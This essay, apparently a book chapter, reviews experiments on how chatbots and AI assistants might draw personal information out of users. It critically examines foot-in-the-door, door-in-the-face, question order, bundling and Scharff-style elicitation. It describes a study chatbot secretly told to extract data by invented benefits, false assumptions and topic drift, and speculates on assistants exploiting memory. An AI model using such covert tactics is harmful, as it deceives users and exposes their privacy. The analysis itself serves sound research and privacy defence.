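Machines have a reputation that a human impostor can exploit only by pretending to be software. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are accurate and impartial. The part relevant to personal information is the belief that machines are safer and more trustworthy than people. *Machine Heuristic* (2019), by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, tested whether the heuristic affects disclosure.

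In one experiment, 160 people recruited online were asked to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was either a machine or a human. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for their credit card details, and people were more willing to give them to the machine. Participants also answered five questions about how they saw dealing with machines. Those who strongly believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans favoured the machine, while the type of agent made no difference to those who didn't believe this.

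The abstract describes people revealing their card information, but participants only reported whether they intended to provide it, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. This is a serious weakness because people predict their own behaviour badly in this field. In a survey of Dutch academics, CREST reports, only 3% said they would hand their office key to a stranger. The comparison between machine and human is more reliable than the absolute level of willingness, because both groups answered the same hypothetical question. The researchers also measured belief in the heuristic rather than assigning it, so believers may have differed in other ways, such as having shopped online for years without trouble.

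Penn State's account suggests that people may trust machines because they think a machine won't gossip or try to use their information unlawfully. The belief about gossip is reasonable, since a travel assistant won't tell the neighbours about a trip to a fertility clinic in Prague. But the user's answers also go to the company that runs the assistant, and Sundar warns that the people behind such systems could exploit this trust.

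Sundar also points out that developers can increase trust by making clear that a system is a machine with no human involved. This is useful advice for honest developers. Rules that require chatbots to identify themselves as software protect people from one kind of deception, but the truthful disclosure may also make people who believe in the heuristic more willing to give a chatbot their card number.

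### Sounding like an expert

Tone is another cue to expertise, and one that a model can easily change. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (Cox, 2024) compared a formal chatbot with a casual one. In the first experiment, a chatbot helping people find life insurance asked 187 users how likely they would be to disclose their income, credit score or medical history. Those asked about medical history saw the formal version as more competent and more appropriate. In the second, 156 people discussed how often they flossed, and those who didn't floss every day gave the formal chatbot more specific answers.

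The second result is more useful because it concerns what people actually wrote, and it also appeared among those with something mildly embarrassing to admit. But flossing habits are a minor secret, and the effect might not extend to debts or an affair. A casual tone may also have seemed out of place in a conversation about health, in which case the lesson is to match the tone to the setting, as with the pretext.

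In a third experiment, 169 people talked over three weeks to a chatbot that either never referred to what they had told it before, quoted their earlier words exactly, or paraphrased them. Users considered the chatbot more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased them, but the exact quotations also raised privacy concerns. A show of competence can therefore remind people how much an assistant has stored about them, although paraphrasing seems to avoid most of these concerns.

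Experts usually give reasons, and a recent experiment suggests that giving reasons may matter more than merely being an AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people at a Russian bank's neuroscience laboratory to respond to 18 moral dilemmas. Before responding to most of them, participants heard answers that the researchers had chosen to go against common moral opinion. These answers came from six actors on a video call, a supposed AI that gave only its choice, or a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The AI answers were actually recordings in a robotic voice.

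The researchers interpret a lower score on their index as more conformity. The average score was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was large by the usual standards of psychology. If the researchers' interpretation is correct, a short justification gave the AI nearly as much influence as six people who all agreed.

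The ranking might not be correct. According to the paper, the index measures distance from the answers of a control group that faced no influence. The planted answers contradicted that group's, so a low score should mean that people stayed independent. The description may just be a slip, but if it is accurate, the ranking runs the other way. Until someone clears this up, the experiment is weak evidence that an AI's reasons persuade people. Participants were also giving opinions on imaginary dilemmas, so they lost nothing by changing their minds.

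### The authority an assistant has

An AI assistant has no right to command. It can't fine or fire its users, and they can close the window whenever they like. Users normally give the instructions. Most people would probably laugh if a recipe assistant told them that the conversation required them to continue, as Milgram's experimenter told participants about the experiment.

The exception is an assistant that speaks for an institution. A tax office, an employer or an insurer can require some answers, and a user may assume that every question from its assistant is compulsory. The assistant's title is also real in such a case. The institution's authority may influence users without threats or supervision. In a 1974 experiment that Simply Psychology describes, Bickman found that people obeyed a uniformed guard more than a civilian, whether or not anyone was watching them, and concluded that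 the guard's power probably came from seeming legitimate. A bank's logo above a chat window could have the same effect, but none of the chatbot experiments above tested this by varying the brand.

Nearly every assistant does have a reputation for being knowledgeable. The Twente experiment is little help in predicting how much this would help an assistant obtain personal information, because a stranger at the office door has no such reputation. The contrast between the hospital studies is more helpful. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and almost all of them held back from giving it. But people usually consult an assistant because they don't know the subject, and often because they have nobody else to ask.

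Suppose someone describes a rash, and the assistant asks about recent sexual partners. A doctor would know whether the question is relevant to that kind of rash, but the user can't tell and will probably answer, since a wrong or missing answer might lead to wrong advice. That risk also gives the user a reason to answer truthfully, which the people handing over passwords in the street didn't have. A user who hesitates has an obvious option, which is to ask the assistant why it needs to know, but the explanation will sound just as expert as the question did.

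## The order of requests: starting small, starting large

Someone who expects a question to be refused can ask for something else first. The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request, in the hope that people who grant it will then grant a larger one. The door-in-the-face technique starts with an excessive request, which people turn down, so that the real one looks moderate. A caller with a pretext has to plan a sequence like this, but an assistant can have one without planning it, because helping someone with a task usually takes several questions.

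### Soap surveys and lawn signs

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, a caller claiming to represent a consumer group phoned women in Palo Alto, California. He asked each woman whether five or six men could spend two hours in her home listing her household products, with freedom to look through the cupboards. He had also called some of the women three days earlier. Each group had 36 women.

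| What happened in the earlier call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| No earlier call | 22% |
| The caller described his organisation and asked for nothing | 28% |
| The caller asked if she would answer some questions, but didn't put them | 33% |
| The caller asked if she would answer eight questions about soap, and put them if she agreed | 53% |

Only about two-thirds of the women agreed to the small request, and none of those who refused it later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser calculated the 53% from everyone in that group, including the women who refused the small request. Excluding them would raise the figure to about 79% without changing the number of women who agreed to the visit.

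In the second experiment, a volunteer asked householders to put up a large, badly lettered sign on their front lawn telling people to drive carefully. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a different person had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half of those who had instead been asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed, although that cause has little to do with road safety and is arguably a reason to refuse an ugly sign.

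### The average effect

Later studies found a smaller effect on average. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined fifteen years of experiments and concluded that foot-in-the-door works, but weakly. In nearly half of the studies, the small request made no difference or reduced compliance. In 1984, James Dillard and colleagues found similarly weak effects for both foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face. Both techniques worked better when the request served a good cause than when the asker stood to gain.

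In these analyses, the average correlation between making a small request first and getting a yes to the larger one was between 0.1 and 0.2. If about half of people would agree anyway, that means 10 to 20 more people in every hundred agree. In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, the gain was about 31 in every hundred.

Jerry Burger's 1999 review explains some of the variation. He argued that a first request starts several processes at once, some making people more likely to agree to the second request and some less likely. The technique works better when people actually carry out the small favour and when the larger request continues it. It can backfire when the same person asks for more straight away, because people feel they have already done their share. An assistant is always the same asker and usually asks again straight away, which could make the technique backfire, but its questions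 nearly always continue the same task, which might make it work better.

### Why one yes might lead to another

One explanation is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do. A woman who has answered questions about soap may conclude that she is someone who helps with surveys, and then act accordingly. Freedman and Fraser favoured an explanation of this kind because it could account for the householders who signed a petition about scenery and then agreed to put up a sign about driving.

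A related explanation is that people dislike being inconsistent. After agreeing to one request, they would feel uncomfortable refusing a similar one, or would worry about how refusing looked. This explanation fits the tiny sign and the large sign well, but the petition less well.

Two results count against another possible explanation, that it is harder to refuse someone after a friendly conversation. The women who had only heard about the organisation agreed to the visit hardly more often than those with no earlier call (10 women against 8). The lawn-sign result is stronger evidence, since different people asked for the small and large favours.

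If the technique depends on embarrassment, it should be weak when software asks, because people can close a chat window without offending anyone. If it depends on what people conclude from their own behaviour, it doesn't matter much who is asking.

A large replication has recently raised doubts about part of cognitive dissonance theory, the best-known account of why people want to be consistent. The theory is that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict. In the standard test, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. They tell some people that the choice is theirs and simply instruct the others to write it. According to the theory, those who chose freely can't blame anyone else for what they wrote, so they should shift their opinion further towards the essay.

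Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with ten people per group. In the replication, free choice made no significant difference, but people who had written against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about a neutral topic.

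This is evidence against the idea that an act binds people because they chose it freely. It also counts against self-perception theory, which Bem offered as another explanation of the same kind of experiment and which gives free choice a role. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who receive an instruction in a psychology study may still feel free to refuse. The shift after writing doesn't establish dissonance as the cause either, because people who have spent ten minutes thinking up arguments for a position may simply have persuaded themselves.

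The replication has much less bearing on the foot-in-the-door technique itself, which could work even if dissonance theory were entirely wrong. The women in Palo Alto did not have to act against their beliefs to answer questions about soap, and the study measured whether they agreed to a second request, not whether their opinions changed.

With personal information, there is also a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a theory of the self. Once a user has told an assistant their salary and rent, telling it their credit card debt reveals less than it would have at the start, because the first two figures already show roughly how they live. Each answer can make the next one seem less revealing, and sometimes the next one does reveal less.

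### Asking for too much

Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the door-in-the-face technique in 1975. They asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. All declined, and half then agreed to the zoo trip. A third group heard the larger request described, but wasn't asked to do it, before being asked about the zoo trip. Of these students, 25% agreed, so the contrast between the two requests can't account for the whole increase.

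Cialdini argued that people agree because the asker seems to have made a concession and they feel they should make one in return. A follow-up experiment supported this. One person made the excessive request and another, who had conceded nothing, made the moderate one. Only about 11% of students agreed to the moderate request, compared with 32% of those who heard it alone.

This effect has held up better than the dissonance experiment. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the zoo study in Germany and reported in 2021 that compliance rates were very similar to those from 1975. So door-in-the-face seems fairly reliable when one person asks another in person to help a good cause.

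An assistant could use door-in-the-face in a budgeting conversation by asking the user to upload a year of bank statements. A user who declines might then agree to type in the balance of each account. The user may even feel careful for withholding the statements, although the balances could be all the operator wanted. Whether people feel they owe software a concession is much less certain. Researchers have tried the technique on language models, but a model's answers can't show what a human user would feel.

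### Easy questions first, or hard ones

People in the Palo Alto and zoo experiments risked losing time rather than privacy. Experiments on the order of personal questions are closer to what an assistant does, but their results conflict on which order works better.

In *A Digital Foot-in-the-Door*, Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2020), of Ben-Gurion University (BGU) in Israel, tested the order of questions on real sign-up forms with a financial technology company that offered digital banking. They varied whether the form asked for the least intrusive details first, and whether it spread its questions over several pages or put them all on one. Starting with the least intrusive details and using several pages each led more people to disclose information and become active users. According to BGU (2020), such forms asked for details including names, addresses and email addresses. In *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms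 for Increasing Information Disclosure Online*, Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2026) added a second field experiment, in a Facebook community of university alumni, and again found that both methods increased disclosure.

These people were signing up for services they wanted, and someone opening a bank account has a reason to give a real name that survey participants lack. This is therefore the most realistic evidence for starting with easy questions, at least for ordinary details.

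The result for separate pages may be more relevant to an assistant than the one for question order. A chat is an extreme case of separating questions, since the user often sees only one at a time. Seeing questions singly could explain part of the gap that Zhan and colleagues found between their chatbots and a voluntary form.

A larger experiment used much more intimate questions. Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure decisions*, asked 1,276 people in Britain 18 questions on topics such as holidays, drug use, sexual preferences and illnesses. An earlier group had rated how invasive each question was. Participants saw the questions from least to most invasive, from most to least invasive, or in random order, and could decline to answer any of them.

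The researchers also varied two other features. Before each question, some participants read that most other people had answered it, some read that most had not, and some read nothing about others. Some also read a reason for the question, some an irrelevant fact about the company, and some neither. The three features had three versions each, which made 27 questionnaires, each given to about 47 people.

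| Feature | Version | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Easy first | 93.9% |
| | Random | 91.4% |
| | Hard first | 89.8% |
| What others did | Most answered | 94.0% |
| | No information | 91.8% |
| | Most declined | 89.4% |
| Statement before the question | A reason for asking | 93.3% |
| | None | 92.0% |
| | An irrelevant fact | 90.9% |

Starting with the easy questions drew the most answers, by a small but statistically significant margin over both other orders. Out of 18 questions, people answered about 16.9 when the easy ones came first and 16.2 when they came last. The difference looks larger as a drop in refusals, from about 10% of questions to 6%. Because nearly everyone answered nearly every question, no technique could have drawn many more answers.

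The reasons had an even smaller effect, adding just over one percentage point compared with no statement. The experiment doesn't show whether they also made the answers more truthful.

Combining the easy-first order with giving reasons and telling people that most others had answered brought the rate to 96.3%, compared with 92.1% for the order alone. Themistocleous and colleagues report this difference as overwhelming, with a p-value of 0.000, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. The combination was not significantly better than just telling people that most others had answered.

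Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, had found the opposite. People in their surveys disclosed most when the questions went from the most intrusive to the least. The researchers traced this to how intrusive each question seemed next to the ones before it. A question about something mildly embarrassing seems harmless after one about something shameful, but intrusive after a series of trivial ones.

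Asking survey questions from most to least intrusive resembles door-in-the-face in that the hardest request comes first. But it can work without a refusal or a concession, because people only need an intrusive question to compare the later ones with.

### What could reconcile the experiments

Both findings could be right, because the studies may have counted different things. Themistocleous and colleagues counted a question as disclosed if the participant gave any answer. The surveys by Acquisti and colleagues asked about sensitive behaviour and counted admissions. In an invented example, a survey asks 100 people whether they have ever driven drunk, and 40 of them have. With one question order, 95 people answer and 20 admit it. With the other, 88 answer and 28 admit it. The first order gets more answers, but the second gets more admissions. At least 15 of the answers in the first order are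 false denials, which a count of answered questions would treat as disclosures.

Participants may also have differed in how guarded they were. Themistocleous and colleagues gave theirs a clear warning by telling them that the questions came from DataACC, a company whose main business was acquiring personal information. Acquisti and colleagues found that raising privacy concerns at the start of a survey changed the effect of question order. A suspicious person who meets an intrusive question first may decide to be careful with all the rest, while a relaxed person may only notice that the questions are getting easier.

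This difference matters for assistants, because most people asking for help with a tax form aren't thinking about who collects their data. In that respect they resemble the unwarned participants, for whom starting with hard questions apparently worked. But they have less reason than a paid survey participant to carry on after an opening question they dislike. Like someone signing up for a new bank, they can close the page. Themistocleous and colleagues also removed 139 people for not finishing or taking too long, so their results leave out anyone who quit because of a shocking first question.

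The best order also depends on what the asker wants. The sign-up forms and the 18 questions both tested how much people disclosed overall, so the results don't show which order works best for getting a single fact, such as the answer to a bank's security question. Starting with the hardest question may make people more willing to answer the others but less willing to answer that one. This would suit a company building profiles, but not a thief who needs only the hardest answer.

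The evidence favours starting with easy questions when people can walk away and the asker wants ordinary details. The evidence is much less clear when the asker wants shameful secrets, or when people haven't thought about privacy. In either case, the order of questions doesn't seem to have a strong enough effect to turn a firm refusal into an answer.

### A bank's chatbot asks for feedback

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020) report the closest test of foot-in-the-door with a chatbot in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*. They recruited people through Facebook groups in Germany and asked them to find out from a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire about the conversation. It first asked half of the participants for something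 smaller, a rating of the chatbot from one to five stars.

The researchers also made some of the chatbots more humanlike. These called themselves Alex, wrote in the first person, asked how the user was and responded to the answer. The others gave the same information about the card without the small talk.

| | No small request | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% agreed | 77% agreed |
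| Humanlike chatbot | 84% agreed | 95% agreed |

This appears to be clear support for foot-in-the-door. After adjusting for participants' age, gender and several attitudes, Adam and colleagues calculated that the odds of agreeing were about two and a half times as high after the small request.

However, the percentages leave out 22 people who refused to give a star rating. The researchers excluded them because their hypothesis concerned people who had granted the small request, and they cite an earlier foot-in-the-door study that did the same. But the comparison groups were not asked for a star rating, so their uncooperative members were not removed. The small request would therefore have appeared to work even if it had no effect.

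Counting the 22 people who refused the small request could reverse the result. If the four groups in the final sample of 153 were about equal in size, roughly 76 people had received the small request and 76 had not. Average compliance with the questionnaire was about 74% without the small request and 86%, or about 66 people, with it. If all 22 refusers would also have turned down the questionnaire, the rate with the small request falls to 66 of 98 people, or 67%, which is lower than the rate without it.

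The groups probably weren't the same size. Adam and colleagues don't report the sizes, but the fit statistics of their regression imply that 120 of the 153 people said yes. Group sizes that match this total and the four percentages give corrected rates of about 65% with the small request and 72% without it, plus or minus a few points. With fewer than a hundred people on each side, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

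The assumption that all 22 would have refused the questionnaire is the least favorable one for the small request. If six or seven would have agreed, the two rates would be about equal, and if more would have, the small request would have the higher rate. But people who won't click on a star seem unlikely to agree to seven minutes of questions. In Palo Alto, none of the women who refused the soap survey agreed to the visit.

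Besides the 22, the study removed another 97 people, nearly a third of those who started, because they failed a check on whether they had noticed what the chatbot did. The check asked whether the chatbot had given its name or asked how they were, and whether it had asked for an evaluation twice. Removing them adds to the doubt, because people in some groups may have been more likely to fail. If so, the remaining participants would no longer be comparable across groups, and no simple calculation could correct for that.

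The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small request makes people more likely to agree to a chatbot's larger one. It gives better evidence that people comply more when the chatbot is humanlike. Among people who never received the small request, where none of the 22 could affect the result, 63% complied with the plain chatbot and 84% with the humanlike one, Alex. But the requests differed slightly, because Alex asked for help to improve itself, while the plain chatbot asked for help to improve the conversation.

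Adam and colleagues also tested whether the small request worked better when people felt more of a human presence in the conversation. It didn't, and they concluded that the technique relies on people's wish to be consistent with themselves. Because the study can't establish that the technique works, it provides little evidence about why it would. Their explanation would be important if true, since the technique should then work equally well when a machine uses it.

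The chatbot asked for feedback, which is very different from asking people to disclose a debt. Those who agreed to the questionnaire revealed nothing about their money or health, and agreeing took only a click on "Yes", because the conversation ended there whatever they chose. They could also see that feedback might improve the service.

In *From web forms to chatbots* (2024), Adam and Benlian, two of the same researchers, studied whether consistency and reciprocity affect what people disclose when a chatbot replaces a form. According to a summary by Themistocleous and colleagues, a chatbot that first gave users something useful was more likely to get their email address than one that didn't. An email address is personal information, though it isn't very sensitive and people give it out every day. The result supports giving users something first, which is different from starting with a small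 request.

The chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues asked for more sensitive details, and those that helped users first obtained no more information than those that asked outright. The trial compared whole strategies and did not test question order, but its results give no sign that a gradual approach is necessary.

### When the task sets the order

Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them save money. The assistant asks for their monthly rent, take-home pay, debts, and employer's name, in that order. The first three questions follow the rising order that worked on the sign-up forms, and an honest financial adviser would probably ask them in much the same way. Only the question about their employer is suspicious, and it would be wherever it came in the order, because a savings plan doesn't require the answer.

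The order of an assistant's questions is poor evidence of what it is trying to do. Doctors and census takers also begin with easy questions, partly out of politeness. An assistant trained on human conversations would probably pick up the habit without anyone intending it as a technique.

The conversation also differs from the experiments in who makes the first request. The women in Freedman and Fraser's experiment were at home when a stranger called, and they first agreed as a concession to him. A user who opens an assistant has already decided to take part, and answers the opening questions to get something for themselves. Under self-perception theory, users might conclude from those answers that they are the sort of person who tells this assistant things, rather than that they are generous with strangers. That conclusion would be more useful to someone collecting data, but no experiment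 described here tested whether users draw it.

An assistant with a memory can also leave a long gap between requests. Burger's review suggests that an immediate second request from the same person can backfire, and Freedman and Fraser left three days between their calls. A scammer who waits three days between calls risks losing the victim, but an assistant can ask for a user's home town in March, while helping with train times, and for their date of birth in May, while planning a party. By then the user may have forgotten the first answer, in which case it is unlikely to make them feel committed. But the operator still has it, and the two details together identify a person much better than either does alone.

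## Bundling: the sensitive question among ordinary ones

People use the word "bundling" for more than one practice. In request bundling, the asker places a sensitive question among ordinary ones so that the other person answers it along with them. A travel assistant does this if it asks for a user's destination, dates, seat preference and date of birth in one message. In bundled consent, one agreement covers several uses. The user may need to give a date of birth to book the flight, but the same click also lets the company keep it, train a model on it and use it to choose advertisements.

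Aggregation works without a sensitive question, because answers such as a home town and a date of birth reveal more together than separately. In a country of 60 million people, roughly 2,000 share any given date of birth, but in a town of 50,000, only one or two do.

### Filling in the optional boxes

The best-known evidence on request bundling comes from web forms. Preibusch, Krol and Beresford (2012), in *The privacy economics of voluntary over-disclosure in Web forms*, paid 1,500 people in the United States to complete a form with ten optional questions. Participants received the money no matter what they left blank. About 87% described the weather or named a favourite colour, and 57% gave their full date of birth. According to Computer Weekly's *Web surfers keen to compromise own privacy, study finds*, 82% gave details about their health. People who filled in every optional field outnumbered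 those who filled in none by ten to one.

Most of them knew they had a choice, since 93% recalled afterwards that the questions were optional. People who had missed the instructions were more likely to give at least part of their date of birth (87%, against 67% of those who had read them). But they were so few that the overall rate would have fallen only from about 68% to 67% if everyone had read the instructions.

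Many participants said they had given so much out of habit, and some couldn't remember entering the information. Many also added details the form hadn't requested. In response to a question about when they had last spent more than $100, 14% also said what they had bought.

The researchers could check only one answer, the name of the participant's web browser, and 96% of the participants who named a browser got it right. This is weak evidence that the dates of birth were true, because hardly anyone has a reason to lie about a browser.

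No group in the experiment was asked only for a date of birth, so the result can't show that people answer a sensitive question because it sits among ordinary ones, though it is often taken as evidence of this. Perhaps 57% would have answered the question on its own. Guides to elicitation commonly recommend asking the important question in the middle of a conversation, on the theory that people remember the beginning and the end best. The experiments described here don't support that advice, because none of them compared a sensitive question in the middle with the same question elsewhere.

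Preibusch and colleagues changed the ordinary questions in two other ways, and both changes affected answers to the sensitive one. When they made the questions about the weather and favourite colour compulsory, people completed 1.3 fewer fields on average and were less likely to give their date of birth. When they instead paid an extra 25 cents for answering those two questions, more people also gave their date of birth, although that answer earned them nothing. Doubling the basic payment did not have this effect.

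An assistant's questions look more like the version with the bonus. Assistants rarely mark a question as compulsory, and a user who supplies a harmless detail often gets a visibly better answer. If the bonus worked by making disclosure feel worthwhile in general, the better answer could have the same effect. This is a guess, though, because nobody in the form experiment was getting help.

Some people may complete a form because they dislike leaving boxes empty, but a chat that asks one question at a time has no visible gaps. A numbered list of five questions from an assistant is more like a form, though the user still has to type the answers and can easily type only four. Malheiros, Preibusch and Sasse point out that people who see no advantage in answering truthfully may protect themselves, for example by withdrawing. Most people see an advantage in answering an assistant, and it's hard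 to tell which of the five answers produces it.

### One yes for several uses

The closest experiments on bundled consent involve shopping. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy*, let people buy a DVD from either of two online shops, identical except that one demanded more sensitive personal data. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost all the buyers chose it. When the prices were the same, buyers used the two shops equally often.

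However, a later study found that more than 80% of consumers choose the company that collects less data when privacy costs them nothing, according to a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. The same post describes a 2007 study in which shoppers paid about 60 cents more to buy from a privacy-friendly retailer, but only when a search engine displayed its privacy rating prominently. The DVD buyers may not have compared the two forms.

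These experiments test whether people will accept a demand for data as part of a purchase. None of them compared one agreement covering every use with a separate agreement for each, which a test of bundled consent would require. It's reasonable to expect that fewer people would agree to training or advertising if they could refuse it and still get the service, but the DVD results don't establish this.

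A comparison might have protected the shoppers, but someone using an assistant has no second assistant beside it that asks fewer questions. In Yildirim's *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (2026), the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor says that many chatbot companies may, by default, train models on anything a user types. A user who gives an income figure for a tax return may therefore also be supplying it for training, without considering that as a separate request. Companies can separate these uses. OpenAI says it uses past conversations to personalise advertisements in ChatGPT only for users who have enabled personalised advertising.

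### The interrogator who seemed to know everything

Request bundling is meant to hide which answer the asker wants. Psychologists have tested whether interviewers can hide this with the methods of Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War.

Scharff had noticed that prisoners tried to resist by saying little and by working out what the interrogator was after so that they could withhold it. They also saw no point in concealing what he already knew. So Scharff was friendly, asked few direct questions and talked as though he knew most of the story. He made statements for the prisoner to confirm, and when he heard something new he showed no interest in it.

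Oleszkiewicz's *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), a doctoral thesis at the University of Gothenburg, compares this technique with direct questioning in three experiments. Participants learned details of an imaginary terrorist attack and played informants who were willing to help only up to a point. The researchers measured how much new information each informant revealed and asked the informants to estimate the amount themselves.

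In the first experiment, researchers interviewed 60 people by telephone and obtained more new information with the Scharff technique than with direct questions. Informants interviewed with the Scharff technique underestimated how much they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it. A plausible explanation, given in a press release on the thesis from the German science news service idw, is that people find it hard to judge their own contribution when the interviewer asks few questions and stresses what he already knows.

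In the second experiment, 119 people were interviewed face to face and allowed to lie. In one version of the technique, the interviewer's claims included the correct answer, and in the other he mixed correct and incorrect claims. The version with correct answers obtained more new information than either the mixed version or direct questions. This does not support the advice, often given in guides to elicitation, to say something wrong so that the other person will correct it, although the mixed version is not a pure test of that advice.

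The third experiment, with 200 people, varied how willing and how able the informants were to help. The technique's advantage was greatest with the less cooperative informants, but informants in general underestimated how much they had revealed.

These results warrant caution because the people who developed the technique also ran the experiments, and their informants had nothing personal to lose. The Scharff technique and direct questions also did equally well on one measure in *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, in which Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman gave the secret to 180 people in groups of three and interviewed each person separately.

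An assistant using the technique would probably draw out little extra information, because most users want to cooperate and the technique helped least with cooperative informants. It is more worrying that informants underestimated how much they had revealed. If this carries over to assistants, a user who has spent an hour confirming and correcting an assistant's assumptions about their finances will come away thinking they said little. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations also has no need to pretend that it knows everything, as Scharff did.

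### A chatbot with four strategies

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested something similar with a chatbot. (This is a different team from Zhan and colleagues, who ran the 502-person trial.) They recruited 84 people in China, mostly students, who each had nine conversations with a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT. Participants brought their own questions about studying, work and daily life, and the chatbot helped with these while secretly trying to obtain personal information. For half of the participants, it sought one particular kind of information in each conversation. For the other half, it collected whatever it could.

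The chatbot had four strategies. It could drift from a comfortable topic towards the sensitive one, make a wrong assumption for the user to correct, mention what other people do, or invent a benefit that depended on the answer. Some participants talked to a chatbot that always used the same strategy, and others to one that picked at random. The adaptive version chose a strategy based on how willing to disclose the user seemed in the conversation and how precise it estimated their answers to be. It also reworded replies to make them seem less intrusive.

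The paper's main results compare these chatbots with one that used none of the strategies:

| Conversations that yielded | No strategy | With a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Any personal information | 54.8% | 97.3% |
| The targeted information, all strategies | 20.2% | 61.7% |
| The targeted information, adaptive version | 32.7% | 73.3% |

The headline figure, a 205.4% increase in obtaining targeted information, is the rise from 20.2% to 61.7%. However, the paper compares the adaptive version's 73.3% with a different baseline, 32.7%, and doesn't explain why the same baseline chatbot has two success rates. The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Taken individually, the six versions with strategies averaged about 57%, which is an increase of about 75% over the 32.7% baseline.

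The 54.8% also doesn't measure what people tell an ordinary chatbot, because even the version without strategies was instructed to obtain personal information and reworded its replies to avoid suspicion. The experiment had no chatbot without such instructions, so it can't show how much people would have said anyway. They would probably have said a good deal, since it's hard to get advice on daily life without describing it.

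### What 84 people can support

The published statistics imply that 42 people talked to a chatbot with a specific target. If they were divided evenly among the seven versions, about six people used the version without strategies, so the 205.4% increase depends heavily on how talkative those few people happened to be. The most reticent participant disclosed about an eighth as much as the most forthcoming.

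The ranking of the strategies is weaker still. If the 54 conversations (six people with nine each) were independent, the adaptive version's success rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, easily enough to cover the gap between it and the strategy of inventing a benefit (63.3%). The real margin is wider, because nine conversations with one talkative person are not independent. The paper's test of the strategies seems to ignore this. It has 244 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations it assumes, but only 42 people took part.

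Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Mentioning what other people do reportedly succeeded in 53.5% of conversations but obtained an average of only 0.31 targeted items per conversation. Since a successful conversation contains at least one targeted item, the average should be at least 0.53.

Ignoring the strategies allows a comparison of larger groups, with 42 participants whose chatbot had a specific target and 42 whose chatbot had none. The comparison shows the share of conversations that yielded each kind of information.

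| Kind of information | Chatbot was after it | Chatbot had no target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
| Tracking, such as location | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical | 55% | 20% |
| Proof of identity | 44% | 0% |

Giving the chatbot a target made little difference to how often people revealed facts about their habits, which came out in most conversations regardless. But it raised disclosure of financial, medical and identifying details by 35 to 47 points. This is the study's most convincing result, and it suggests that somebody has to steer the conversation before people reveal such details.

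To protect participants' privacy, the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true. Participants said afterwards that they had used real information, but the researchers acknowledge that some may have made things up.

The study also can't isolate the effect of bundling requests. Every version of the chatbot mixed its probing with help on the user's task, so there was no unbundled question for comparison. The strategy most like bundling, drifting from an easy topic to a sensitive one, succeeded in 49.5% of conversations. That was the second-lowest rate of the six strategies, but with so few people per strategy, the ranking also means very little.

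Zhang and colleagues also claim that the attack works with small, freely available models, because results didn't differ significantly among three models of different sizes. But those models only handled the planning and rewording. GPT-4o, the largest commercial model in the study, generated every reply, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack works with small models alone.

### When the question fits the task

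The task affected how much information the targeted chatbots obtained. They averaged 0.89 targeted items per conversation about studying, 0.76 about work and 0.54 about daily life. Every participant had all three kinds of conversation, so differences between people can't explain this. The task made no significant difference for chatbots without a target.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that studying and work lead more naturally to subjects such as money and achievements. For instance, a question about a part-time job will hardly surprise a student who wants help planning a term. This agrees with the evidence on pretexts that people noticed whether a question belonged in the conversation. Surrounding a sensitive question with ordinary ones may therefore achieve little unless the sensitive question seems ordinary too.

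Two conversations from the study show the difference. A student preparing for exams mentioned being distracted by an online game. The chatbot offered to send personalised reminders, a service it had made up, and the student gave it a phone number. In the other conversation, an employee was organising project files, and the chatbot claimed it could connect to the company's internal system with the employee's login details. The employee refused because company policy forbade sharing them.

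The second story was about as relevant to the task as the first. It failed because the employee already had a rule that didn't require judging whether the chatbot's explanation was good. Most people have such a rule for passwords, but few have one for their salary or the street they live on.

Many participants later described the questions as part of getting good help. One believed the chatbot was asking for more information to do the task better, which was probably true for many of the questions. Another found the chatbot so enthusiastic that refusing felt difficult.

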